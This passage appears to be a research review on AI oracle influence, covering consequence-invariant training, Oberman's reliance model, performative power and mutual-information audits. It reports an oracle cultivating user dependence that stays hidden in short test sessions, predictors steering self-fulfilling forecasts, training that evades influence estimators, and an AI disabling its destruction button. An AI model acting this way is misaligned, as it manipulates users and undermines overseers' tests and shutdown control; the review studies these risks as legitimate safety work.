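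This works less well in the hospital, where no forecast passes the test. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold could then release the forecast that comes closest to passing. Here that is 70 per cent, which is only 20 points off. But releasing it leaves the patient without extra care, which is the same result a score-maximising forecaster would produce. The staff should instead ask for the risk under each option, because this kind of training gives a predictor no incentive to misstate it.

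### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues state the requirement of having no stake in outcomes informally and formally. Informally, nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of the real, predicted or desired consequences of its answers. This also applies to choosing between saved versions of a network, because developers who released two versions and kept the one with the better score might keep the one that causes bank runs. In a 2025 talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio explained why anticipated consequences matter too. Training that rewarded low errors in the future could favour a predictor that gave biased answers to persuade engineers to give it more computing power.

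The formal version uses symmetry. Suppose somebody will toss a fair coin tomorrow. We could swap "heads" and "tails" in every possible future without altering the past or any of the starting probabilities. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of all relabellings $\sigma$ of possible worlds with these two properties. A predictor is consequence-invariant if

$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{C}$$

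and a training process is consequence-invariant if

$$\Pr(Q \to Q') = \Pr(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q') \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in \mathcal{C}$$

where $\Pr(Q \to Q')$ is the probability that one step of training turns the predictor $Q$ into $Q'$, and $\sigma Q$ is $Q$ with the relabelling applied to its questions. A training process that gave a bonus for making the coin land heads would fail, because after the swap it would be giving a bonus for tails. The posterior passes because it depends only on the data, which are in the past, and on the starting probabilities, and the relabelling changes neither. A half-trained network will almost certainly fail because its errors are lopsided, so Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the training.

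Their main example is a marker that moves along a number line, one step left or right at a time. Before each step, the predictor announces the probability that the marker will go right. If the announced probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the marker goes right with that probability.

Every forecast in this range is self-fulfilling, so a predictor can be perfectly accurate and still steer the marker. For example, it could announce 3/4 whenever the marker is to the left of +5, 1/4 whenever it is to the right, and 1/2 at +5. In the long run, the marker would spend about 78 per cent of its time within one step of +5. Under the quadratic rule, this predictor would even outscore one that always announced 1/2, because it would get 0.625 on most steps instead of 0.5.

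Consequence-invariance rules it out. Each future starts out exactly as likely as its mirror image, with left and right swapped, so this swap is one of the relabellings in $\mathcal{C}$. An invariant predictor must therefore give a step to the right from position $z$ the same probability as a step to the left from $-z$. If $b(z)$ is its bias, meaning the announced probability of going right minus 1/2, then

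$$b(-z) = -b(z)$$

A function with this property is called odd. The table shows the bias that different kinds of steering require.

| Target | $b(-8)$ | $b(-3)$ | $b(0)$ | $b(3)$ | $b(8)$ | Odd? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | No |
| 0 | +1/4 | +1/4 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | Yes |
| Whichever of +5 and −5 is nearer | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | +1/4 | −1/4 | Yes |

To steer to +5, a predictor must push right at both −3 and 3, which an odd function can't do. But an invariant predictor can still steer to 0, which is its own mirror image, or to the nearer of two mirror-image targets. Additional symmetries give more protection. If the positions form a ring and the marker starts at a random position chosen after the predictor's release, all positions are interchangeable, and an invariant predictor can't steer to any particular one.

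Real outcomes are rarely so symmetrical. Swapping a bank's survival with its collapse in every possible future, for example, would generally change the probabilities of much else. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many suitable symmetries there are, but they don't analyse this. The protection also depends on the starting probabilities. The random-walk result assumes that all forecasting rules are equally likely beforehand. If the starting probabilities already made it certain that the released predictor would steer to +5, steering to +5 would count as consequence-invariant.

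### The guardrail and the safety bound

Even with a harmless target, training passes through many imperfect networks, and some of them might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by adding a guardrail and a bound on the probability that it fails.

The designers first choose a harmful event $H$. Before the scaffold releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of $H$ with and without the release. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of $H$ by at least a set threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor gives a 55 per cent probability that it would, and a 30 per cent probability that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the probability of harm without the answer were 1 per cent, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of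 harm by about 42, so the scaffold would withhold it.

The same predictor gives the answers and assesses their risks, so one that underestimated harm in enough important cases would disable its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the overall log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit. They sort predictors into narrow bands by training loss, and then define two numbers. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band at the random start of training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make this fraction within a band. The theorem is that at every step of training,

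$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

For example, if at most one in a billion starting networks in each band is dangerous, and training can raise this fraction at most a thousandfold, then the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. This bound holds within each band, so it also holds for the average over all bands.

The result is reassuring only if both numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice. Their argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small applies to harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would require it to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If one network in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only a fraction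 $10^{-20{,}000}$ of networks would make all 10,000.

They present this figure only as an illustration. It depends entirely on assuming independence, which their theorem doesn't do. Networks generalise, so one that underestimates the harm of flattery in one conversation will probably do so in others. If one network in a hundred made this error everywhere, the dangerous fraction could be close to 1 in 100.

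Bengio used a similar calculation in the 2025 talk to measure agency in bits. In the board game Go, perhaps one move in a hundred is good enough, and a player makes about a hundred moves, so the probability of playing a winning game at random is $10^{-200}$, or about 664 bits. Unlike empowerment, this score measures how unlikely a system would be to achieve a result by chance. A verifier that wins a contract for Ash with a single yes-or-no verdict scores only 1 bit. The argument that highly agentic predictors are rare therefore offers little protection when one answer is enough to cause the damage.

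The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on consequence-invariance. If nothing in training depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers, training could favour the dangerous networks only by accident, for example because they had some other feature that training rewards. This argument is plausible but unproven. The theorem doesn't cover harm from a single mistake, errors caused by poor data, or interactions between several predictors.

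### Honest influence and the empowerment penalty

An empowerment penalty would increase as people came to trust an honest predictor. Suppose engineers follow a verifier's verdicts 60 per cent of the time at first, and 99 per cent once they have learned to trust it. The verifier's potential empowerment rises from 0.029 to 0.919 bits per verdict, so a penalty on this score would become about thirty times as large even if the verifier kept giving the same honest verdicts. Consequence-invariance would not penalise this trust, because it concerns why training selects an answer, not how often people follow it.

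The random walk shows that empowerment can also miss dishonest steering. The predictor that steers to +5 and one that always announces 1/2 could both announce anything from 1/4 to 3/4, so both have a potential empowerment of 0.189 bits per step. Each makes only one announcement at any given position, so both have an effective empowerment of zero. The symmetry, by contrast, rules out the predictor that steers and allows the other.

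However, consequence-invariance doesn't limit the damage from accidental errors. If a million people act on a posterior based on misleading data, the harm can be large even though nothing in training favoured it. A cap on the interface would still be useful here, but the guardrail might not be, because its estimates of harm come from the same posterior.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues concede that consequence-invariance is "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". To show that a predictor violates it, an auditor would have to find a relabelling that affects the relevant events. Passing such a test would also reveal little about training, since a predictor that always answers 1/2 is invariant no matter how its developers made it.

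They reply that developers should be able to build the property into the training objective. For example, they suggest splitting the training loss into one part for explaining past records and another for predicting the future, and preventing the second part from changing what the network learns from the first. They haven't yet shown that this satisfies the formal definition. An auditor would need the training code, the data and the rule for choosing between saved versions of the network, so a customer who received only the finished predictor could not check the claim.

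Critics also doubt that there is a sharp line between agents and predictors. A network that is intelligent enough and can affect the world might develop something like a goal, and selecting networks for accuracy might favour one that pursues accuracy as its goal. Bengio and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that such a network would be harmless unless it made coordinated errors about harm, and that networks which make such errors are rare. Their reply therefore depends on the case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$.

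Incentives can also come from outside the training run. Hudson lists several ways a predictor might learn to steer events even if its training never rewards steering directly. One is economic competition. If customers keep only the forecasting services whose published forecasts came true, the market selects predictors for the effects of their forecasts, even if every developer follows Bengio and colleagues' rule. Another is generalisation, in which a network trained only on historical data might behave differently once its answers can affect events.

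Critics of the 2025 version of Scientist AI also objected that a predictor which ignores its own effects will be wrong about the world it is in. This is true of the counterfactual oracle, as the 26 companies showed. It applies less to the 2026 design, in which the predictor can estimate what would happen after any given forecast, and only the training has to ignore the consequences.

Critics have also argued that a system can't learn what causes what without acting on the world. This objection applies mainly to data that nobody collected to study causes, since the predictor could learn from records of experiments that people have carried out. Bengio and colleagues simply assume that the data become informative enough as the dataset grows.

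The predictor may also contain information that its statements don't reveal. The design encourages it to reason in plain-language statements that people can inspect, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it might have knowledge it can't express this way. Asked at the 2025 talk which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of these statements might drift during training. For example, the predictor might come to use "This action is harmless" in a slightly different sense from its users. Bengio had arguments against this but could not rule it out, and suggested comparing the predictor's use of language with that of an ordinary language model.

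### The lack of experimental tests

LawZero announced the safety argument in July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), and said that the paper proposed concrete experiments to test its assumptions. In late November, LawZero's research page listed no experimental test of consequence-invariant training. The one experimental paper it described in detail was about whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations. The system was still under construction that month, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The closest experimental evidence therefore comes from Hudson's simulation and the experiment with 26 fictional companies, which tested different methods on very small problems.

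Bengio and colleagues describe some tests they would like to see. One would query a predictor about the same claim in two forms, as a fact and as something a person said, to check that it distinguishes the two. Another would train many networks from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training losses. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

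## Influence that passes through the people who use the answers

Even a predictor with no stake in outcomes has influence if people act on its answers. How much it has depends on where the auditor decides the channel ends. If the channel ends at the screen, a yes-or-no oracle has 1 bit of influence per answer, and only changing the output format can alter that. If it ends at the reader's decision, the influence also depends on how often the reader follows the oracle's recommendations.

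Influence is easier to measure at the screen, but the score there is the same whether everybody ignores the oracle or everybody obeys it. Measuring at the decision distinguishes the two cases, although the score then depends partly on the readers, whose trust in the oracle may change after the audit.

### Reliance that grows with use

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman of McGill University and LawZero models this change. At step $t$, the user follows the oracle's advice with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The oracle's own messages can raise this reliance:

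$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta(m_t)(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $\delta$ is the rate at which reliance fades, $\eta(m_t)$ is how strongly the message $m_t$ builds it, and $1-\varepsilon_t$ is how much further it can grow. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later they follow the route turn by turn and couldn't work it out alone.

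For a numerical example, suppose an investor asks a yes-or-no oracle every week whether to buy shares in some company. Left alone, the investor never buys. At first they follow a "yes" only one time in ten, but each good answer closes a fifth of the remaining gap to complete reliance ($\eta = 0.2$, $\delta = 0$). After a "no" they never buy, and after a "yes" they buy with probability $\varepsilon$. The capacity of this channel is

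$$C(\varepsilon) = \log_2\!\left(1 + \varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}\right)$$

| Good answers so far | Chance of following a "yes" | Influence at the screen | Influence over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 bit | 0.055 bits |
| 5 | 71% | 1 bit | 0.509 bits |
| 10 | 90% | 1 bit | 0.769 bits |
| 20 | 99% | 1 bit | 0.959 bits |

The oracle has given only good advice, yet its influence over each decision is about seventeen times what it was at the start. The investor has good reason to rely on an adviser with this record, but if the twenty-first answer is a disastrous "yes", they will almost certainly follow it. At the start, they would probably have ignored it.

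An auditor who tested one answer at launch would correctly report 0.055 bits for that day. Empowerment computed over many steps could in principle include the later growth, but the auditor would need to know in advance how each answer will change the investor's reliance.

### An oracle rewarded for approval

Nobody in this example wanted the investor to become dependent. Oberman's main results are about an oracle that benefits from dependence because its reward is the user's approval, and users who already rely on it approve more readily. In each round, the reward is

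$$r = q(m) + \alpha\varepsilon$$

where $q(m)$ is the approval that the message earns by its content and $\alpha\varepsilon$ is the bonus from reliance. The oracle can answer as helpfully as possible, or it can "cultivate" by sending a flattering or engaging message that is slightly less useful. Cultivating costs $c$ in approval now and raises reliance later.

The best choice depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, the weight that the next round's reward has relative to this one's. Cultivating pays if $\gamma$ is above

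$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{\alpha\eta + c(1-\delta)}$$

and reliance is still low enough. With $\alpha = 1$, $c = \eta = 0.1$ and no fading, the threshold is 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.45$, the oracle does best by always answering helpfully. At 0.55, it does best by cultivating twice, which raises reliance from 0 to 0.10 and then 0.19, and answering helpfully from then on. More patient oracles stop later: reliance reaches at least 1/3 when $\gamma$ is 0.6, 8/9 when it is 0.9 and about 0.99 when it is 0.99.

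The length of the relationship matters in the same way. Suppose that cultivating is slower ($\eta = 0.01$), that $\gamma$ is 0.95, and that the operators wipe the oracle's memory after every session, which returns reliance to zero. A cultivating message in the first round loses the oracle 0.1 immediately and adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. In a 15-round session, the later gains are worth 0.097 after discounting, which is less than the loss, so an optimal oracle doesn't cultivate. A sixteenth round raises the gains to 0.102, which is enough to make cultivating worthwhile. A developer who tested an optimal oracle in 15-round sessions would therefore see no cultivating, and could then release it into longer sessions where it would cultivate.

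### Why a check at launch can miss the loss

Oberman measures a user's power by what they can guarantee, meaning the best result they can secure by their own choices whatever the oracle says:

$$G(\varepsilon) = \max_{a}\,\min_{m}\, V(a, m; \varepsilon)$$

The user picks a way of acting $a$, the oracle picks its messages $m$, and $V$ is the value of the result by the user's own standard. Suppose in each round the user can do a hard task worth 1 to them or an easy one worth nothing, and the oracle always recommends the easy one. The user can then guarantee $1-\varepsilon$ per round, which is 0.81 when reliance $\varepsilon$ is 0.19.

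Oberman proves that greater reliance never increases this guarantee, whatever the user values. The proof assumes the oracle can recommend anything the user might have done anyway. If the oracle could only say "do B" but earned approval when the user did A, it would earn more approval if the user ignored it.

Suppose a regulator certifies at launch that reliance is low, and also requires that no single message shift the user's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, $\varepsilon$. Every message passes, because a message affects behaviour only when the user follows it, which happens with probability $\varepsilon$. Meanwhile, $\varepsilon$ can keep rising. Oberman proves that the level of reliance at launch puts no useful limit on the eventual loss unless the deployment's time horizon is also known. For any loss short of total, a sufficiently patient oracle will cause a larger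 one.

A permanent cap on reliance does better. If $\varepsilon$ can never exceed $\bar\varepsilon$, the guarantee is at most $\bar\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ below what the user could achieve alone from the same situation. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a cap of 5 per cent, this bound still allows a loss of up to 5, when the most anyone could obtain is 10.

A cap also doesn't undo what has already happened. Suppose a user can lose their pension for good by following one bad recommendation, and the oracle makes such a recommendation every month. With a 10 per cent cap, the chance that they still have the pension after 20 months is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent. Memory wipes remove the incentive to cultivate the user's trust if sessions are short enough, but they don't restore the pension or limit the trust that a user brings to each session.

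It is also unclear who could enforce a cap, since reliance is the user's habit, not a software setting. The operators could show the user advice on only one question in ten, but this would make the oracle far less useful.

In this deliberately simple model, the user either obeys or ignores the advice and never learns from it, whereas a real driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. The model also leaves out changes in what the user wants and the loss of skills through disuse. The approval bonus is assumed rather than measured. Scientist AI isn't trained for approval, so the results about cultivation don't apply to a version that works as designed. But the investor's growing reliance doesn't depend on an incentive to win approval, so it could happen with any accurate predictor.

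### Evidence from users

Conversations with AI systems change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, whereas earlier research had almost entirely measured attitudes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy and finance in which talking to an AI changed behaviour more than reading flip cards did. However, a model steered towards manipulation did not change behaviour significantly more than an unsteered one. A measure of influence over behaviour might therefore give both models similar scores.

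There is less evidence about how reliance grows. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to disempower the user, for example by distorting their view of reality, though the rate was much higher for topics such as relationships. Some users appeared to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them. Conversations with potential for disempowerment became more common over time, but this could reflect changes in who used Claude and what for, as well as growing reliance.

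Users often report that AI increases their agency. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore, who consistently linked sustained use to such gains. The researchers conclude that trust alone doesn't explain how people use these systems, which counts against a model that represents reliance as a single number. But perceived gains don't rule out the loss that Oberman describes, because the driver who can no longer find the way may still feel more capable.

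Comparing heavy and light users won't settle whether a chatbot affects the people who use it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

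### Performative power

Regulators of online platforms have a similar measurement problem. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed measuring how far a firm can change what its users do:

$$P = \max_{f}\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\big[d(b_i, b_i^f)\big]$$

The firm has $N$ users, and $f$ is a change it could make to its system. For user $i$, $b_i$ describes what they do now, $b_i^f$ describes what they would do after the change, and $d$ measures the distance between the two. Performative power is the largest average distance across users that any such change could produce.

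Suppose 1,000 people use an oracle for health advice, and the developer could alter its answers so that 300 of them exercised 20 minutes less each day. The average change would be 6 minutes, so the developer's performative power would be at least 6 minutes a day. Unlike a score in bits, this figure is in units people care about, and an auditor can choose an outcome that reflects the stakes.

To measure this influence, an investigator must choose the users, the outcome, the distance and the possible changes, and then find the causal effect of at least one change. This takes an experiment or a situation that resembles one. The investigator doesn't need to know how the system works or what the firm wants.

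For example, Hardt and colleagues used an earlier study of search advertising, which estimated the effect of position by comparing adverts whose ranking scores fell near the cut-off between the first and second slots. Moving an advert to the first slot added 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of 21 per cent on the second slot's average of about 0.023. Performative power over clicks was therefore at least 0.0048. The calculation assumes that what one person sees doesn't affect what another person clicks on. This is riskier to assume for an oracle, because people repeat its answers to each other.

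An auditor of a chatbot also has to decide which effect to measure. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effects of deploying one system instead of another, having one conversation instead of another, and cumulative exposure. An afternoon's experiment can't measure the last of these. To test whether reliance grows as Oberman's model predicts, researchers would have to randomise people's use of the system and follow them for months.

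Like most estimates of empowerment, each experiment gives only a lower bound on the firm's power, since the firm may have a more powerful option that nobody tested. Hardt and colleagues derive upper bounds for a simplified market where users change their behaviour only if they gain by it. In this market, a firm's power depends on how much better its service is than the alternatives, and two firms with interchangeable services can each have none. An oracle's users could similarly ask a second oracle, but that would help little if both had the same faults or if people had stopped checking.

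Another of their theorems connects influence with the incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. A firm can fit its predictor to existing data, or choose the predictor that does best after people have reacted to it. The second approach can lower the firm's average loss by at most $4LP$, where $L$ is how quickly the loss changes with people's behaviour. If $L$ is 1 and $P$ is 0.01, the reduction is at most 0.04. When influence is low, there is little to gain from steering people, so even someone who worries only about incentives has a reason to want low influence.

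High performative power isn't necessarily harmful, but Hardt and colleagues regard it as a sign that a case needs investigating. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, adds that the legal relevance of performative power depends on which outcome and changes the investigator chooses.

### When a predictor becomes part of an agent

Another program may use the answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could turn their non-agentic predictor into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal and continually telling it what happened next. A simple program could do this.

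1. List the available actions.
2. For each action, ask the predictor how likely the goal is if the program takes that action.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Add the result to the next round of questions, and start again.

Each answer may be an honest probability, but the program as a whole pursues the goal. Critics of Scientist AI similarly argued that a network that rates chess moves is only a classifier, but becomes a player once somebody connects it to code that plays the top-rated move. They think people could easily build such agents by accident. Defenders reply that it is still safer to start with a system that becomes an agent only if somebody adds such code.

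The added code changes the predictor's influence. Suppose a warehouse program chooses one of eight suppliers every day, and the predictor gives each supplier a 16-bit probability of delivering on time. The predictor outputs 128 bits a day, but it has at most 3 bits of influence over each day's order because the program can only choose among eight suppliers. If the same eight numbers went to a manager who never read them, the predictor's influence would be zero, and no audit of the predictor alone could distinguish this case from the first.

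Goal-directedness is easier to locate. In this example, the goal is in the code around the predictor. If the owner sets the program to choose cheap suppliers over punctual ones, the program will send the predictor different questions and place different orders, but the predictor will still give the same answers to the old questions.

Influence on the world is a property of the whole system, so an auditor should measure it with the surrounding code and the usual readers in place. A certificate of low influence would have to specify the permitted surrounding code and lapse when somebody changes it. Consequence-invariance depends on how developers trained the predictor, so an auditor can assess it without knowing how customers will use the product. Bengio and colleagues want technical guardrails, security measures and laws to stop people from turning the predictor into a dangerous agent, which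 no property of the predictor alone could prevent.

### Measuring the power that people keep

An auditor could instead measure what happens to the people. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose this in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which roughly counts the goals that a person could attain:

$$W_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} V_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

$V_h(g)$ is the probability that person $h$ attains goal $g$ if they pursue it. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, usually 2, so that reliable options get more weight. With $\zeta = 2$, someone who is certain to attain whichever of four goals they pursue has 2 bits of power, while someone with a 50 per cent chance at each has $\log_2(4 \times 0.25) = 0$ bits.

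This measure can distinguish an honest oracle from a dishonest one. Suppose a traveller may want to reach either of two towns, but the fork has no signposts. They ask an oracle which road to take, follow its answer nine times out of ten and otherwise take the other road.

| Adviser | Chance of reaching the chosen town | Traveller's power | Oracle's potential empowerment over the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
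| None | 50% | −1 bit | — |
| Honest oracle | 90% | 0.70 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Oracle that always lies | 10% | −5.64 bits | 0.531 bits |

The two oracles have the same influence, but the measure of human power credits only the honest one.

The traveller's power score doesn't reflect their dependence on the oracle, however. They can count on a 90 per cent chance only while the oracle stays honest. By Oberman's standard, which assumes the worst possible messages, their guarantee has fallen from 50 per cent to 10, even if the oracle never lies. In Oberman's words, "Kindness does not restore the guarantee". The better measure depends on how confident one is that the oracle will stay honest. Oberman's may be too pessimistic for a well-tested predictor, but if the predictor might have a hidden goal, the power score would stay high until the oracle lied.

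The 2026 successor, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives a similar formula from explicit axioms and combines the scores of many people so that the least powerful count most. With one setting of its parameters, if two people have 1 bit each, no gain to one can make up for the other losing theirs.

It also allows for human mistakes, which empowerment does not. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular wrong one. A menu of 19 options gives them about 2.4 bits of power, while a menu of 100 gives 1.5, because they choose wrongly more often. An AI that maximised the person's empowerment would offer all 100. In another example, the person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and the AI does best by asking for confirmation once.

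Heitzig and Potham acknowledge several drawbacks. An AI with this objective might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It might gain more power for itself than for anyone else, for instance by making discoveries that only it could understand. In their toy model, it usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. Its model of human behaviour might also be wrong in a way that suits its objective, making people seem more capable than they are.

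### What happens to bystanders

Helping one person can reduce another's power. Yang and colleagues tested this in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, each with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each took the shortest path to their own goal. The assistant learned either to increase the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help with it. The researchers measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps and compared it with a baseline in which the assistant acted randomly.

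| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant maximised user's empowerment | Bystander lost empowerment: assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% of grids | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The last row shows how much the objective matters. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze them. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to intervene.

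Some of the losses came from what the assistant didn't do. In one grid, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because moving it would never help the user. This counts as a loss only when compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box, and not when compared with having no assistant.

The estimates also differ from the paper's formal definition, which uses the assistant's learned behaviour. The published algorithm tries each of the bystander's possible first moves and assumes everyone else moves at random. It therefore measures how the assistant has rearranged the grid, but not whether the assistant would block the bystander's next move.

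Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant rewarded for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 grids where the original had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached their goals significantly less often. An oracle's users may face the same conflict, for example when it tells one commuter about the last free parking space.

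### Whether human power suits an oracle

To apply these measures to an oracle, an auditor would need a list of goals its readers might have, a model of how they respond to its answers, and a comparison with what they could do without the oracle. Counting the possible answers requires far less information. The measures would also give only an estimate of harm, not an upper bound.

Training an oracle to increase human power would also conflict with giving it no stake in outcomes, because the training would favour answers for their effects on people. An audit can create the same conflict if developers train several predictors and release the one whose users keep the most power. They would then be selecting a predictor for the consequences of its answers, which Bengio and colleagues' rule forbids. They could avoid this by finalising the predictor before the audit and using the audit only to decide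 who may use it, for which questions and through what interface.

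## How a low score can be reached without low influence

If developers finish a predictor before the audit, it can get a misleadingly low score only by accident. The risk is greater if they train against the score or release whichever version scores lowest, because both practices favour anything that lowers the score. The score may then fall because the predictor has less influence or because the measurement no longer detects its influence. Similarly, if a hospital pays its surgeons by survival rate, the rate may rise because they operate better or because they turn away the sickest patients.

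### Penalising a lower bound

Most estimators that work on large systems give lower bounds on mutual information. A developer who penalises one is really penalising

$$\text{estimate} = I(A;Y) - \text{gap}$$

where $A$ is the oracle's answer, $Y$ is the outcome, and the gap is the information that the estimator fails to find. For a robot that seeks empowerment this does no harm, since a higher estimate means either more influence or a smaller gap. But an oracle under a penalty can lower the estimate by widening the gap. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, make the general point that lower bounds don't suit tasks in which the aim is to minimise mutual information.

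For example, suppose an oracle recommends one of two savings accounts at random, and its readers always take the advice and write to their bank. A careful person could tell from each letter which account the oracle had recommended. The oracle's true influence is 1 bit. The auditor's estimator is a neural network that reads the letters and guesses the recommendation. If it is right nine times out of ten and gives each guess a 90% probability, the estimate is 0.531 bits. Further training of the oracle might change how it phrases its advice, and so how readers phrase their letters, until the network does no better than chance. The estimate would then be zero, although readers would still follow every recommendation.

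This can happen without the oracle intending to deceive anyone. Training keeps changes that lower the total loss, whether they reduce the influence or widen the gap between the influence and its estimate. The developer can retrain the estimator whenever the oracle changes, but this helps only if the estimator can learn to read the new letters.

Large amounts of influence are especially hard to detect. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, found that when the true value is high, the usual lower bounds are either much too low or very erratic. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that this isn't just a weakness of particular estimators. If a method makes no assumptions about the data and gives a lower bound that is right 99 per cent of the time, then with $N$ records that bound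 will almost always be below

$$\frac{2\ln N + 5}{\ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

With a million records, this is about 47 bits. An oracle that writes 500 tokens can have up to about 8,300 bits of influence, so a developer could cut its influence from 8,000 bits to 100 without changing the bound.

Choosing a better estimator is hard. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds and found that none was best on every problem. In one test on image data, the WKL estimator's error equalled the true mutual information at every level up to 3.3 bits, as if it always returned zero. A related estimator, KSG, was almost exactly right on the same data but did worse than WKL on several other problems. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, 2025) reports that there are no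 accepted tests for detecting when neural estimators fail. Neural estimators can be reliable when a few underlying factors account for the whole dependence, but an auditor may not know whether this is true of an oracle and its readers.

Picking the lowest-scoring of several finished systems can produce a low score even if the estimator is right on average. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of an oracle, each with exactly 1 bit of influence, and the random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The lowest of the 100 scores will be about 0.5 bits. Measuring that version again on new data would correct this, but it would not correct an error that affects every measurement of that version, such as one caused by failing to record an important outcome.

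### Outcomes the auditor doesn't record

An oracle that answers questions about medicines might have a large effect on whether patients drive after taking their tablets, but no effect on whether they take them. If the auditor records only whether patients take their tablets, the score is zero. Penalising this score would not train the oracle to reduce its effect on driving.

An auditor who records more outcomes can still miss influence by examining them one at a time. Suppose an oracle's advice determines whether two committee members vote the same way or opposite ways, but each member is equally likely to vote yes or no in either case. The advice then shares 1 bit of information with the pair of votes but none with either vote alone.

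In their work on low-impact AI, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed tracking billions of features of the world. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of such proposals, gives air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples. Someone still has to decide how much each feature matters. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions push the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison.

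Adding an irrelevant feature can also mislead in the other direction by raising the score to its maximum, as the agent's own position did in the T-maze. It is safer to measure influence at the readers' decisions, as the data-processing inequality implies, and to analyse all the decisions together. But a message may change no decisions now and still close off the user's options later, which *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* gives as one reason for measuring the oracle's power and the user's power separately.

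### Effects that arrive late

Krakovna and colleagues give an example of a robot that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase later falls off and breaks. The vase is still intact when the state is compared with the baseline immediately after the robot's action. By the time the vase breaks, the baseline now includes a vase on the belt, so the robot is never penalised for the damage.

To remedy this, they simulate what would happen if the robot did nothing more after putting the vase on the belt, and compare this with what would have happened if the robot had never put the vase there. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, which still misses anything that happens after that moment. Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later moments, giving distant ones less weight.

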